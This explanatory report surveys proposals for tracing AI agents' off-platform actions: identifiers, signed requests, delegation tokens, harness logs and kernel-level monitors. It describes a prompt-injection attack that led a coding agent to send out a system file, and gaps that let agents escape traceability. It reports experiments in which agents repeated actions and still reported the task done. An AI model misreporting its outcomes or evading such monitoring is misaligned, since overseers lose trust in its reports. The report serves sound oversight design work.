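# Proposals to make off-platform AI agent actions visible to model providers and auditors

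## How a proposed tool call becomes an action the model provider cannot see

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model not only produces text but also takes actions, such as sending an email, editing a file or refunding a payment. Several companies usually share the work. A *model provider*, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, runs the model and sells access to it through an API, an interface that other companies' software calls over the internet. An *integrator*, which some authors call the deployer or the operator, builds a product on the model, such as a shop's support assistant. The product sends requests to outside *services* such as payment processors, mail servers and websites. The *owner* is the person or organisation the agent acts for.

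The model provider's computers take in text and images and mostly return text. When an agent acts on a system that the provider does not run (an *off-platform action*), the provider sees the model's request and whatever the integrator's software later sends back about the action, but not the action itself. Researchers and companies have proposed making these actions more visible through marks that identify agents, logs, live monitoring, signed records from services, comparison of records that different parties keep, and reports of what agents did. How much each proposal can prove depends on who writes the record and at what point between the model's request and its consequences they write it.

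### The tool-calling loop

With each request to the model, the integrator sends a list of tools, with each tool's name, description and arguments. The model can answer in prose or with a *tool call*, a structured request to run a named tool with particular arguments. A tool call is only a proposal. The model "never runs anything on its own", according to Anthropic's developer documentation page *How tool use works*.

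The software that surrounds the model and does run things is the *harness*. One pass through the loop goes like this:

1. The harness sends the model provider the conversation so far, along with the list of tools.
2. The model produces a tool call, which the provider returns to the harness.
3. The harness decides what to do with the call. It can run it as written, fill in or change arguments, ask a person for approval, or refuse.
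4. If the harness goes ahead, its code typically sends a request to a service. The service may act or not, and its answer may or may not arrive.
5. The harness writes a *tool result*, the text that the model will read as the outcome, and sends it to the provider with the rest of the conversation. The model then makes another call or gives its final answer.

Anthropic runs a few tools, including web search, on its own servers. But it reports that the vast majority of its tool traffic goes to tools that integrators define and run themselves.

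The integrator has a lot of freedom in both directions of this loop. For calls leaving the model, OpenAI's guide *Function calling* advises integrators not to make the model supply facts their code already has. If the code knows the order number from an earlier menu, for example, the guide recommends a refund function with no parameters, and the code adds the number afterwards. This is sensible because it keeps the model from mistyping the number, but it also means that OpenAI may receive a refund proposal that does not name the order.

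The provider can learn even less from the tool result than from the tool call. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* requires a result to identify the call it answers, but the content and the error flag are both optional, so an empty result is valid. OpenAI leaves the format of the result to the integrator. Its sample code includes a stand-in for an email tool that prints the message, sends nothing and returns the status "sent". In the sample answer, the model tells the user that it has emailed Bob. The code comments label the stand-in as a demonstration, but OpenAI could not distinguish it from a working email tool using only the tool call and the result.

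The integrator therefore controls the best place to observe an agent. Anthropic (2026) made roughly this point in comments to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body. It divided an agent into the model, the tools, the harness and the environment the harness runs in, and called the harness the natural place for logging because every action passes through it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) similarly describes the model as proposing or selecting an action, and the harness as setting the conditions under which that proposal has any outside effect.

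### One refund, paid twice

Suppose a customer returns an $80 item from a $200 order at an online retailer. The retailer's support agent, which runs on a model provider's API, proposes one refund of $80. The retailer's code sends the request to a payment service, which pays the refund, but the service's response is lost. The retailer's code treats the timeout as a failure and sends the request again. The payment service processes this as a new refund and pays another $80. This time the response arrives, the code returns the text "ok" to the model, and the agent tells the customer that $80 is on its way.

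Stripe's *Advanced error handling* warns that after a broken connection, the client may not know whether Stripe received or executed the request. The standard remedy is an *idempotency key*, a unique label that the client attaches to a request so that the service can recognise a repeat and return the original answer without acting again. A retry with a new key can start a second operation, and the retailer's code in the example either made a new key or used none. Adyen's *API idempotency* also describes a limit on refunds, which by default cannot total more than the amount the merchant collected on a payment. That rule would have stopped the second $80 refund on an $80 order, but it would allow two $80 refunds on a $200 order.

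Four things have come apart here. The *proposal* was one refund of $80. The *execution* was two requests for $80 each. The *effect*, meaning the lasting change in the world, was that $160 left the retailer's account. The *report* was "ok". Each party holds some of these pieces:

| Party | What it has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | One tool call for $80, the result "ok" and the agent's closing message | Any sign of the timeout, the second request or the second payment |
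| Retailer (integrator and owner) | The tool call, the timeout, the retry and one successful answer, if its code logs them | Knowledge that the timed-out request went through, until it checks the payment service's records |
| Payment service | Two refund requests and two payments | Knowledge that the agent proposed only one, and perhaps that an AI model was involved at all |
| Customer | $160, and a message promising $80 | Any idea of where the mistake happened |

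The payment service knows the exact effect and has no reason to think it wrong, because a customer with a $200 order might well have returned two items. The retailer can work out what happened if it investigates. Stripe tells clients in this position to inspect the request in its dashboard and to use webhooks, the messages Stripe sends to a client's server when something happens on an account. The model provider has no comparable source to check.

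*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how often agents duplicate an effect in this way. It used a sandbox of six simulated services, injected faults such as timeouts and late executions, and graded 25,930 episodes against a ledger of what the services had actually done. Under instructions to act exactly once, the strongest models repeated an action in only 0.5% of episodes if the request had gone through, only its acknowledgement was lost, and the model could look up the outcome. They repeated it in 56% of episodes if the timed-out request was still in flight. In the case closest to the retailer's, client software retried requests without telling the model, which cut the share of episodes in which the task succeeded with no duplicated effect from 72% to 50%. In 90% of the episodes that produced a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed.

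These rates were measured under deliberately injected faults, so they don't estimate how often real shops pay twice. Repeating a call to Li's simulated refund tool also could not issue a second refund; the risk there was in actions such as charges, emails and deployments. The experiment does show that an agent's own report of success is almost no evidence that an effect happened only once.

Li also proves a limit on what even a careful integrator can find out. Suppose a request times out and the service does not accept idempotency keys. The request may have been lost, or it may only be delayed and execute later. Until a delayed request executes, every lookup returns the same answer in both cases. Software that is certain to finish the job when the request was lost must eventually send it again, and if the first request was only delayed past that point, the second duplicates it. Waiting helps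 only if someone knows the longest possible delay, and few services publish one. So even a harness built to report accurately may have no way of knowing a call's effect when it writes the tool result.

### What Anthropic could learn from a million tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is the most detailed public attempt by a model provider to look at off-platform actions. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API. Its model, Claude, then examined each call along with the system prompt (the integrator's standing instructions) and the conversation up to that point. Claude scored the call for risk and autonomy on scales from 1 to 10 and judged, among other things, whether a person seemed to be involved. Anthropic grouped similar actions into clusters and left out any with too few calls or customers. For privacy reasons, its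 researchers could not read the underlying data themselves.

By Claude's ratings, only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, typically emails to customers. About 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way.

All three figures record only what appeared to be true of the calls. The 0.8% that appeared irreversible amounts to about 8,000 calls in the sample, but it is not the share of agents or tasks that do something irreversible. Nearly half of all the calls were for software engineering, where an agent may edit the same files repeatedly, and sampling by call gives such an agent more weight than one that sends a single payment and stops. Anthropic also found in manual checks that Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so it treats its estimates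 of involvement as upper bounds. The estimates can also miss human involvement, because a customer may have people review actions downstream, where Anthropic cannot observe them.

Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot tell whether the financial trades Claude orders are executed, and it believes that many of the apparent data thefts in the sample were security tests. It also cannot reliably link separate API requests into sessions, so it could rate individual actions but not reconstruct their combined effect. An identifier shared across an agent's requests would help. The retailer's refund would have entered this dataset as a single call for $80, rated on the conversation that led up to it, and the second payment would not have changed the statistics.

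The same study shows that a provider can see more when it also makes the harness. Claude Code is Anthropic's own coding agent, so the company can follow a piece of work there from start to finish. Anthropic could measure how long Claude ran before stopping. The median turn took about 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. New users let Claude act without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and very experienced users did so in over 40%. New users interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and experienced users in around 9%. For its API customers, Anthropic had to rely on Claude's guess from context, which put some form of human involvement at 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the complex ones.

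Both cases use the same family of models, but different parties control the harness. Even with Claude Code, Anthropic has to guess what some actions did. If the agent runs a command that deploys software to another company's cloud, a session record can hold the command and the text that came back, which are again a proposed action and a report of its result.

### What "visibility" means, and who wants it

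*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) supplies much of the vocabulary for this discussion. It defines visibility as information about "where, why, how, and by whom" AI agents are used, and assesses three ways to get it. *Agent identifiers* show other parties that an agent is involved in an interaction, and possibly which one. *Real-time monitoring* analyses an agent's activity as it happens, so that problematic activity can be flagged or blocked. *Activity logs* record some of an agent's inputs and outputs for later investigation. The paper presents these as options that need more study and does not call for their immediate adoption.

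In their paper, a "deployer" is whoever operates an AI system and serves it to users. This includes companies that offer a finished agent and companies that offer only the underlying model, so the term can mean either an integrator or a model provider. A "tool or service provider" is the company behind an outside service. Their main analysis assumes that the deployer can see the agent's inputs and outputs, and can therefore attach identifiers, monitor and keep logs. A separate section covers agents that people assemble or run without going through a deployer, where cloud companies and outside services would have to do more of the checking.

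The assumption holds in the retailer's case but does not help much. The model provider sees both the tool call, which is an output, and "ok", which is an input, but the second $80 appears in neither. Chan and colleagues note that a deployer's logs may be better for understanding how a tool affects the agent, and the tool provider's logs for understanding the tool's impact. But they group together as deployers both companies that run the harness, which would know about the retry, and companies that only serve the model, which would not.

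Model providers and auditors also want visibility for different reasons. A model provider wants to improve its models and restrict harmful uses of them, so it needs to know which kinds of proposal tend to end badly and whether the model or something downstream was at fault. In the refund case the model's proposal was correct, but a provider that knew only about the double payment might retrain the model anyway. The provider also lacks context for judging how much an action matters. Anthropic told the US government that whether an action is consequential often depends on deployment details that are not available to the model. Patterns across many customers will often serve the provider's purposes as well as any single case.

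An auditor, whether a regulator, an outside examiner or an investigator after an incident, checks conduct. They ask who allowed the agent to issue refunds and up to what amount, whether the retailer's code followed the payment service's instructions on retries, and whether anyone noticed the extra $80 and corrected it. Shi and DiFranzo similarly distinguish developers, who need detailed trajectories, exceptions and the state of the environment, from auditors, who need to know where a record came from, which permissions and policy versions were in force, and what decisions the organisation kept on file. Shi and DiFranzo doubt that one record can serve everyone without translation.

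Shi and DiFranzo's survey of 63 public papers and documents about agents suggests that the auditor's needs get less attention. Monitoring traces were clearly visible in 37 of the documents, independent validation of the agent's work in 4, and a way to recover from a wrong action in 2. Shi and DiFranzo picked documents rich in technical detail, and a company may have controls it does not write about, so the counts describe only what is public. The model provider's and auditor's needs can also conflict over a single record. A provider looking for patterns in failed refunds does not need the customer's name or order number, but an auditor investigating a complaint about a particular $80 refund will probably need both.

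## Identifiers that trace an action back to an agent

In the refund example, the payment service has an exact record of two $80 payments but cannot connect them to the model that proposed only one. An agent identifier on the requests could connect them, especially if it is specific to the person the agent acts for or even to a single tool call.

For a model provider to learn of a problem through an identifier, the service has to store the identifier with its record of what it did. Someone then has to notice the problem and work out from the identifier whom to tell, and the company they contact has to match the identifier to something in its own records. The retailer in the refund example is the most likely to notice the problem, when it checks its accounts, but it has little reason to tell the model provider about a fault in its own code.

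The process is more likely to work in a case that Chan and colleagues describe, in which a regulator receives reports that an agent is running financial scams. If the agent's transactions carry an identifier, the regulator can look the agent up and ask its deployer to investigate it or shut it down. The regulator would contact either the integrator or the model provider, depending on what the identifier contains.

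### What to mark, who can read it and how specific to be

The designer of an identifier first has to decide which outputs will carry it. An API request can carry one in a header, which is a short labelled field. An image needs a watermark, but Chan and colleagues warn that adversarial users may easily remove it. They also suggest marking only significant outputs, such as purchases or requests for computing power above some threshold. A threshold leaves smaller actions unmarked, so a rule that marked refunds over $100 would miss two $80 requests.

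The designer also has to decide who can read the identifier. For a financial transaction, Chan and colleagues list the bank, the other party and the company behind the bank's API as possible readers. Other agents may also need to read it for anyone to spot harms caused by interactions between agents. The list for the transaction does not include the model provider, which would not normally see a mark that the retailer's code adds after receiving the tool call.

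A generic identifier that marks an action as an agent's is enough to count how many refunds agents request, but an investigator needs to know which agent acted. Chan and colleagues think a unique identifier for each running copy of an agent may require cryptographic methods to verify where the agent came from.

They call the extra information attached to an identifier an *agent card*. For the retailer's support agent, a full card might contain:

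- the underlying model, its evaluation results and any previous incidents;
- this particular agent's tools, permissions and goals, and whether a person or another agent started it;
- the companies and people involved, such as the retailer, the model's developer and the cloud company.

With such a card, someone who found the double refund could go straight to the model provider. The card would also show whether the agent had permission to issue refunds. It would not reveal the retry, because a card describes an agent, not what happened to one of its requests. It can go out of date if the retailer switches models and forgets to update it. Chan and colleagues point out that fuller cards are more intrusive and take more expertise to analyse, and they suggest matching the detail to the risk of the activity.

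### Signed web requests

Websites have traditionally recognised automated visitors by their network address or by the User-Agent header, a line of text in which the visitor names its software. Anyone can copy the text, and customers of cloud companies often share or inherit addresses. *Web Bot Auth* replaces these clues with a cryptographic signature. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the current draft, which works as follows:

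1. Whoever runs the agent creates a pair of keys. They keep the private key secret and publish the public key at a web address, by default a reserved location on their own domain.
2. For each request, the agent's software signs chosen parts of the message with the private key. It adds three headers: the signature, a list of what the signature covers and when it expires, and the address of the public key.
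3. The service, or a security company in front of it, fetches the public key from that address or uses a stored copy.
4. If the signature checks out, the service can log the address and use it to limit, allow or block the agent's requests.

A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at that address signed those parts of the message. It does not prove who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. Because the identifier is the web address, websites can still recognise an operator that changes its keys. The operator can also abandon the address and start again under another one. Meunier and Major say the protocol is for honest clients that want websites to recognise them.

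A signature is evidence only for the parts of the message it covers. It must cover at least the destination's domain. Covering the request body is optional, because most automated traffic only fetches pages and has no body worth signing. But a refund request usually carries its amount in the body, so a minimal signature on the retailer's request would still verify if the amount were changed from $80 to $800. Anyone who copied the signature could also reuse it on the same domain until it expired, and the draft recommends an expiry of no more than 24 hours. A payment service would normally also require the retailer's secret API credentials, so a copied signature alone should not move money. But unless the retailer also signs a digest of the body, the signature is poor evidence that the agent asked for $80.

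If the retailer's server signs both refund requests, the payment service learns only that they came from the retailer's agent, because it can already identify the retailer from its API credentials. It still cannot tell that the agent proposed only one refund. The draft calls for a new signature on each request, so a retry that follows the draft looks like a new request. The model provider learns nothing, and the published address leads to the retailer.

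### Who signs so far

Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, proposed Web Bot Auth in May 2025. That October, Cloudflare (2025) announced that Mastercard and American Express would use it in their programmes for shopping agents and that Visa was building related protocols into its own. The working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, did not adopt the draft until 1 September 2026, according to the document history of the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). It is still a draft, and this version expires in March 2027.

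*Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already signs its outgoing requests, while Google signs only some of its requests and calls its implementation experimental. Google also advises websites to keep checking network addresses by default and to treat signatures as a supplement.

Meta appears to have started signing its agents' requests in October 2026. From around 12 October, Jérôme Segura, a researcher at the bot-detection company DataDome, noticed signed requests from at least two Meta agents, including Muse, an assistant that browses and shops for people from cloud servers. Meta had announced nothing, according to *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026). Segura described the number of signed requests as relatively small, without giving a count or percentage, and said DataDome still needed other detection methods.

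Those unsigned requests are a large gap in traceability. Muse sends most of the AI agent requests that one security firm sees (Southern, 2026, *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees*). But most of the agent requests in the firm's data went to product and search pages rather than checkout, so many of them probably changed nothing that anyone would need to trace.

Even if Meta signed everything, a shop would see one identifier for all of Muse's users. If one of them used it to abuse the shop's returns policy, the shop could block all of Muse or put up with the abuse. Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes this as a problem of intermediaries that hide the user from the website. Cloudflare's existing remedy is the *Hashed User ID*, an opaque code it creates from the username when someone logs in to a website. The code stays the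 same each time that username appears on that site. Lee, in *Announcing Cloudflare Account Abuse Protection*, says Cloudflare does not log or store the username itself as part of this service. The website can then block one account without blocking the agent's other users. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports that Cloudflare promoted this use in November 2026.

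A Hashed User ID identifies an account, so it works whether a person or an agent is typing. It is different on every website, which protects users but prevents investigators from using it to follow one agent across several services. It also depends on a login, so it would not distinguish shoppers who check out as guests. Cloudflare's *Account Abuse Protection* documentation describes the feature as opt-in and in early access for certain enterprise customers. In the refund example, the account at the payment service belongs to the retailer, so a Hashed User ID there would group the two payments with everything else the retailer does. The model provider would not see any of this activity.

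### Access tokens that identify the user and the agent

Meunier and Major leave delegation out of Web Bot Auth, so its signatures cannot show whom an agent acts for or what that person allowed. An *access token* can show both. It is a credential that software presents to a service to show what it has permission to do. Many access tokens come from systems built on OAuth, the standard that lets a person give an app access to an account without sharing the password.

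If an agent uses its user's token, the service's log will attribute the agent's actions to the user. A delegated token identifies both the user and the agent. One OAuth extension, token exchange, has one field for the user and another for the party acting on the user's behalf. The acting party's field can also contain an earlier acting party, so a token can record a chain of delegation. The system that issues the token fills in these fields, and the service has to trust it.

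For the refund, a delegated token might identify the retailer's returns department as the user and the support agent as the acting party, and permit refunds up to $100. The payment service could then record whose authority the agent acted under, and the retailer could tell the agent's refunds from those its staff made. An auditor with access to either company's records could check whether the agent had exceeded its limit. But both $80 requests would pass, since each is under $100 and the token is valid both times. A token good for only one refund would have stopped the repeat if the retry reused it. The model provider would still learn nothing, because the token passes between the retailer, the system that issued it and the payment service.

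The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is considering how to apply these standards to agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper published in February 2026, proposed a project to test existing identity tools, including OAuth, and publish a practical guide. One aim is to link agents to specific users so that someone remains accountable for what the agents do. NIST asked the public what information an agent's identity must include, whether that identity should last longer than a single task, and how to handle an agent acting "on behalf of" someone.

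The project would begin with agents inside enterprises, where an organisation has more control over the agents and the systems they use. Booth and colleagues initially exclude external agents from untrusted sources and leave public-facing agents for possible later work. This omits many of the cases where tracing is hardest. A retailer can keep a register of its own agents, but a payment service has to deal with agents from thousands of retailers, and it did not set up and cannot inspect most of those agents.

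The comment period ended on 2 April 2026 and drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST has since released a summary of the comments and now takes feedback on a rolling basis (NCCoE project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*). Its staff have continued to write about the subject, most recently in October in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). But the description of Galluzzo's conference session on 10 November still called the demonstration project "planned". In September, NIST (2026) finalised more general guidance on protecting access tokens from misuse. This matters here because someone who uses a stolen token can make the log point to the wrong agent.

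### Session and call identifiers

To connect the payment service's record to the model's proposal, the harness has to pass on a value that both the payment service and the model provider store. Neither a signature nor a token makes this connection. The ID that already links each tool result to its call would work. The harness could also put this ID in the refund request, for example in a reference field that the merchant can fill in.

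If the retailer's code passed the call ID to the payment service and the retry copied it, the payment service's records would show two payments with the same ID. The retailer could then see that one request from the agent had produced two refunds. Without the ID, the two payments could equally have come from an agent that asked twice. If someone sent the ID and both payment records to the model provider, and the provider had kept its own records, it could find the original call and see that the model had asked for only one refund.

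A *session identifier* covers a larger unit of work. The harness creates one value for a whole task and sends it with every API request to the model provider. Anthropic could have used such a value to link the separate requests in its study of tool calls. Linking requests helps distinguish twenty small refunds in one task from twenty refunds for twenty customers. Session identifiers are also easy to introduce, because services do not have to change anything. But unless services also receive the identifier, it only links proposals and tool results to each other and adds no information about effects.

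These identifiers depend on the integrator's code, which can omit the value, use the same one for unrelated tasks or generate a new one for each attempt. The last mistake is plausible in the refund example, where the code may already have made a new idempotency key for the retry. Web Bot Auth can help a little because it lets an agent's software sign extra headers. A signed session header would show that the signer supplied the value, but not that the value was correct.

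Session identifiers can also reduce privacy. If a payment service, an airline and a pharmacy all receive the same one, they can compare records and learn what one person did at all three. Meunier and Major advise signers to avoid information that would let others connect activity across contexts. A separate ID for each tool call reveals less to the services and would be enough for the refund, but the model provider or integrator then has to record which calls belong together.

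### Where the trail breaks

Someone who steals a signing key can send requests that appear to come from its owner. Web Bot Auth has no way to revoke a key. The owner can only remove it from the published list, and each service will keep accepting it until the service's stored copy of the list expires. The example in the draft allows services to store the list for a day. A service that cannot reach the list must keep its old copy so that an outage does not block every honest agent, but this can also keep a stolen key working longer.

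A log of valid signatures can also point to the wrong company even when nobody has stolen a key. If a service looks up keys without checking which web address they belong to, an attacker can sign with its own key and claim someone else's address. The owner of that address could not detect this, because the service never contacts it.

Agents that work through an ordinary browser are harder to identify. An agent running in its user's own browser may send requests from the user's computer, with the user's login and no signature, so it looks like the user to the service. Meunier and Major state that an unsigned request is not evidence of a human, a bot or an attempt to hide. Some developers have reasons to leave their agents unmarked, an issue in Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity. Counts of agent activity based on identifiers are therefore likely to be too low and to miss the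 people who most want to avoid scrutiny.

An agent can pass part of its work to a sub-agent, and Chan and colleagues note that there are no established methods for detecting this. Suppose the support agent gives the refund to a sub-agent that runs on another company's model. If the sub-agent uses its parent's token, the payment service will record only the parent. A token that includes the chain of delegation would show both, but only if the harness requests a new token each time one agent hands work to another.

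For a model provider, the most basic limitation of these identifiers is that they often name another company. Cloudflare has a category called "signed agents" for agents that end users direct. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* explains that the infrastructure or remote browser such an agent uses signs its requests. According to Rijo, Amazon's AgentCore platform signed browser traffic with one key for the whole service as of September 2026, and Amazon planned separate keys for customers. A website harmed by one of those agents would learn that the request came through Amazon's platform. Amazon would then have to work out which customer was responsible, and the customer would have to work out which model had proposed the action. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent is much easier to trace because OpenAI both signs the requests and runs the model.

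Adding the model's name to the identifier would shorten the search, but the name alone may not be enough. An integrator can use several models in one task, such as one to plan the work and another to write the tool calls. Only the harness can record which model proposed which action and what the integrator's code did with the proposal.

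## Activity logs and real-time monitoring where the agent runs

An identifier helps an investigator only if someone kept a record to match it to. The most detailed records can come from the computers where the agent runs, because the software there receives the model's proposed actions and carries them out.

The outermost layer in Anthropic's four-layer account of an agent is the environment, the machine or container where the harness runs. It sets hard limits, such as which files the agent can open and which addresses it can contact. Anthropic argues that most security testing focuses on the model, although the harness and the environment have more effect on how much damage a failure causes. A model that obeys a malicious instruction hidden in a web page can do far more damage on a machine with wide file access and stored passwords than in a closed container with few tools, but the model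 provider might receive the same tool call in both cases.

A company can record an agent's actions in the harness, in the operating system and network underneath it, or, for some tools, on the model provider's own computers. These are the records each place could produce of the double refund:

| Place | Who normally holds the record | What it could contain | What it would lack |
|---|---|---|---|
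| Harness | The retailer | The tool call, the result "ok" and, if the refund code keeps its own log, the timeout and the retry | Whether the timed-out request moved money |
| Operating system and network | Whoever administers the machine | The times of one or two connections to the payment service | Usually the amounts, because the traffic is encrypted, and whether money moved |
| Tool that the model provider hosts | The model provider | Both requests and the timeout, if the refund code ran there | Whether the timed-out request moved money, and anything the retailer runs elsewhere |

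### What the harness can log

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for the records that software keeps of its own operation, is developing conventions for AI agents. Its basic unit is the *span*, a record of one operation with a start time, an end time and named fields. Spans nest to form a *trace*. In the example trace in OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, one `invoke_agent` span covers the whole run and contains a `chat` span for each call to the model and an `execute_tool` span for each use of a tool.

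OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines an `invoke_agent` span whose fields include the agent's ID, name and version, a conversation ID, the model requested and the model that answered. For tools, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists the tool's name and type, the call's ID, arguments and result, and the type of any error. The name of the model that answered is useful when an integrator uses several models. A separate "provider" field is less reliable because it mainly identifies the record's format. OpenTelemetry warns that this field may not match the actual model provider, since many companies' models are available through an interface that copies OpenAI's.

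If the retailer logged everything, the entries for the refund might look like this:

| Entry | Part of | Start | Length | Main fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. `invoke_agent` | – | 14:02:05 | 15 s | Agent: support, version 3.1; conversation: conv_52 |
| 2. `chat` | 1 | 14:02:05 | 2 s | Model that answered; reason for stopping: tool call |
| 3. `execute_tool` | 1 | 14:02:07 | 11 s | Tool: issue_refund; call: call_A; arguments: order 1047, $80; result: ok |
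| 4. Payment request | 3 | 14:02:07 | 10 s | Amount: $80; idempotency key: k1; error: timeout |
| 5. Payment request | 3 | 14:02:17 | 1 s | Amount: $80; idempotency key: k2; succeeded |
| 6. `chat` | 1 | 14:02:18 | 2 s | Reason for stopping: finished |

With this log, anyone at the retailer could find the fault in a minute. One tool call led to two payment requests with different idempotency keys. The retailer still can't confirm from the log that the customer received $160, but the timeout in entry 4 is a reason to ask the payment service.

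The two most important entries come from the refund code's own logging of its web requests, which the retailer has to set up separately from the agent spans. Without them, a log that fully followed the agent conventions would show one successful refund, because the conventions require an error field only if the operation *ended* in an error, and this one ended in "ok". The only hint of trouble would be that a simple refund took 11 seconds.

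OpenTelemetry's default settings remove even more, leaving out arguments and results unless someone opts in, because these can contain sensitive information. By default, entry 3 would have the tool's name, the call's ID and the 11 seconds, but no order number or amount. For production systems that handle sensitive data or large volumes, OpenTelemetry recommends storing message contents separately and putting only a reference in the span. The retailer could then let its engineers read the timings while restricting who reads customers' messages.

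The `execute_tool` span has no standard fields for some things an auditor would want to know, such as who approved the refund, what limit applied at the time and what changed as a result. Integrators can add their own fields, but these may differ between companies. Chan and colleagues suggest that logs could also record changes to the agent itself, such as what it writes to its memory. They point out that some harms appear only after an agent has stopped running. An investigator may then need old logs, and may have to combine two agents' logs if the second continued the first one's work.

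The conventions are also unfinished. OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and as of 21 August they were still marked "Development" and had no official release (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*). The fields above come from the version before the move. An auditor comparing logs from two companies would need to check which version each one used.

Several widely used coding agents can already export records in OpenTelemetry's formats, including OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Microsoft's Copilot in VS Code. Copilot's export is meant for the user, and by default it goes to an address on the user's own machine. Google Cloud offers a monitoring service that calculates error rates and token usage (roughly, the amount of text the model processes) from traces in this format. These figures help a company keep its agents fast and cheap, but they would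 not flag the refund, because it counts as a successful tool execution.

### Matching operating-system events to model requests

Anthropic's reason for logging in the harness, that every action passes through it, holds for tool calls but not for the many actions one call can start. When a coding agent runs a project's tests, for example, the test script might delete old files, download software and contact several servers, while the harness handles only the command and its printed output. In *AgentSight*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) object to relying on logs from the agent's own software because a single shell command can escape them.

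The operating system handles every file, process and network connection on the machine, whichever program requested it. Several recent research tools record this activity with *eBPF*, a Linux feature that lets an administrator attach small programs to events in the kernel, the core of the operating system. The agent's developer does not have to change anything. However, it is hard to tell which of the thousands of events on a busy machine came from which model request.

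AgentSight infers which events on the machine resulted from a model's response. It reads the agent's messages to and from the model at the point where the encryption software handles them as plain text. It then looks for events that occur shortly after a response, using a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds, in processes that the agent started directly or indirectly. It also checks whether a file name, web address or command in the response reappears in the event. A second AI model checks the combined trace for anything suspicious.

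In one test, a web page with hidden instructions led a coding agent to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model recognised the attack. Monitoring made three programming tasks take an average of 2.9% longer. But Zheng and colleagues report case studies rather than error rates, so it is unclear how often the second model would raise a false alarm on ordinary work.

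These clues work poorly when an action happens much later. An agent might write a script that the machine's scheduler runs overnight. The agent did not start that process, and the model's response is hours old. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, replace most of the inference with labels:

1. When the agent sends the model a new prompt, AgentLoupe gives the exchange a number and attaches it as a label to the part of the program that sent the prompt.
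2. Any process that a labelled process starts inherits the label.
3. When a labelled process writes to a file, AgentLoupe stores the label against that file. A program that opens the file later receives the label, even if the agent has stopped running. Labels can also pass between programs that communicate over a network connection.
4. The next independent prompt gets a new number. If an earlier task influenced the new one, AgentLoupe records a link between the two numbers without merging the tasks.

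An investigator who starts from the overnight script's activity can then follow the label back to the exchange that produced the script. Bao and colleagues measured the cost by running Claude Code on three tasks, five times each, with and without monitoring:

| Task | No monitoring | AgentSight | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 167.1 s | 174.7 s (+4.5%) | 174.7 s (+4.5%) |
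| Writing code | 100.4 s | 102.9 s (+2.5%) | 108.4 s (+8.0%) |
| Compiling software | 23.0 s | 23.4 s (+1.7%) | 24.8 s (+7.7%) |

Passing labels accounts for most of AgentLoupe's overhead in the second and third tasks. Small differences mean little because the number of exchanges with the model varies between runs. For example, AgentLoupe with labels switched off appeared to make compiling 0.1% faster.

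Bao and colleagues also tried AgentLoupe on two attacks. In one, the harmful action ran after the agent had exited, and in the other, a file from one session changed what the agent did in a later session. AgentLoupe traced both back to the original exchange with the model. They argue that AgentSight could not have done so, but they did not run it on these cases. They also have not measured how often labels reach unrelated activity or fail to reach related activity. The two cases show that a label can survive a long delay, but an auditor would want those error rates before treating a label as proof of what caused an action.

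*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler tool that adds less running time but reveals less. It puts a single mark on processes and ordinary files to show that they are connected to the agent. It does not read the model's messages, so it can link an altered file to the agent but not to a particular request. In tests on two types of processor, it added between 0.2% and 3.5% to running time. Cui and colleagues chose to mark too much in some cases because they would rather include an unrelated process than lose track of a short-lived one. A mark therefore does not prove that data passed from the agent to the marked file.

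Operating-system records are strongest as evidence of effects on the machine itself. Agent-Warden, for example, records a file write only after the kernel confirms that it succeeded, so the record is close to proof of the effect. For an outside service, operating-system records show only the connection. The retailer's operating system would have recorded its code contacting the payment service twice, or perhaps only once if the code reused an open connection. AgentSight and AgentLoupe inspect encrypted traffic to find the agent's exchanges with the model, but they are not designed to interpret refunds.

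A company can also record traffic where it leaves the network, which Anthropic calls the choke point for data leaving the system. This is a natural place to block destinations as well as log them. Some companies send all their requests to AI models through a *gateway*, which can record which model answered, how long it took and what it cost. Wang, whose company sells a gateway, acknowledges that it misses local tools and any calls that bypass it.

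All of these records belong to whoever runs the machine or the network. For the retailer's agent, that is the retailer or a cloud company working for it. The model provider gets none of them unless the retailer sends them.

### Tools on the model provider's own computers

When a model provider runs a tool on its own system, it does not have to rely on the integrator to report what happened. For example, if the model writes a program to analyse a spreadsheet and the provider runs it in a *sandbox* (an isolated computing environment), the provider can record the program, any errors and the finished file. OpenTelemetry's tool type field can record part of this difference in where tools run, because it separates tools that the client's software runs from tools that run on the agent's side.

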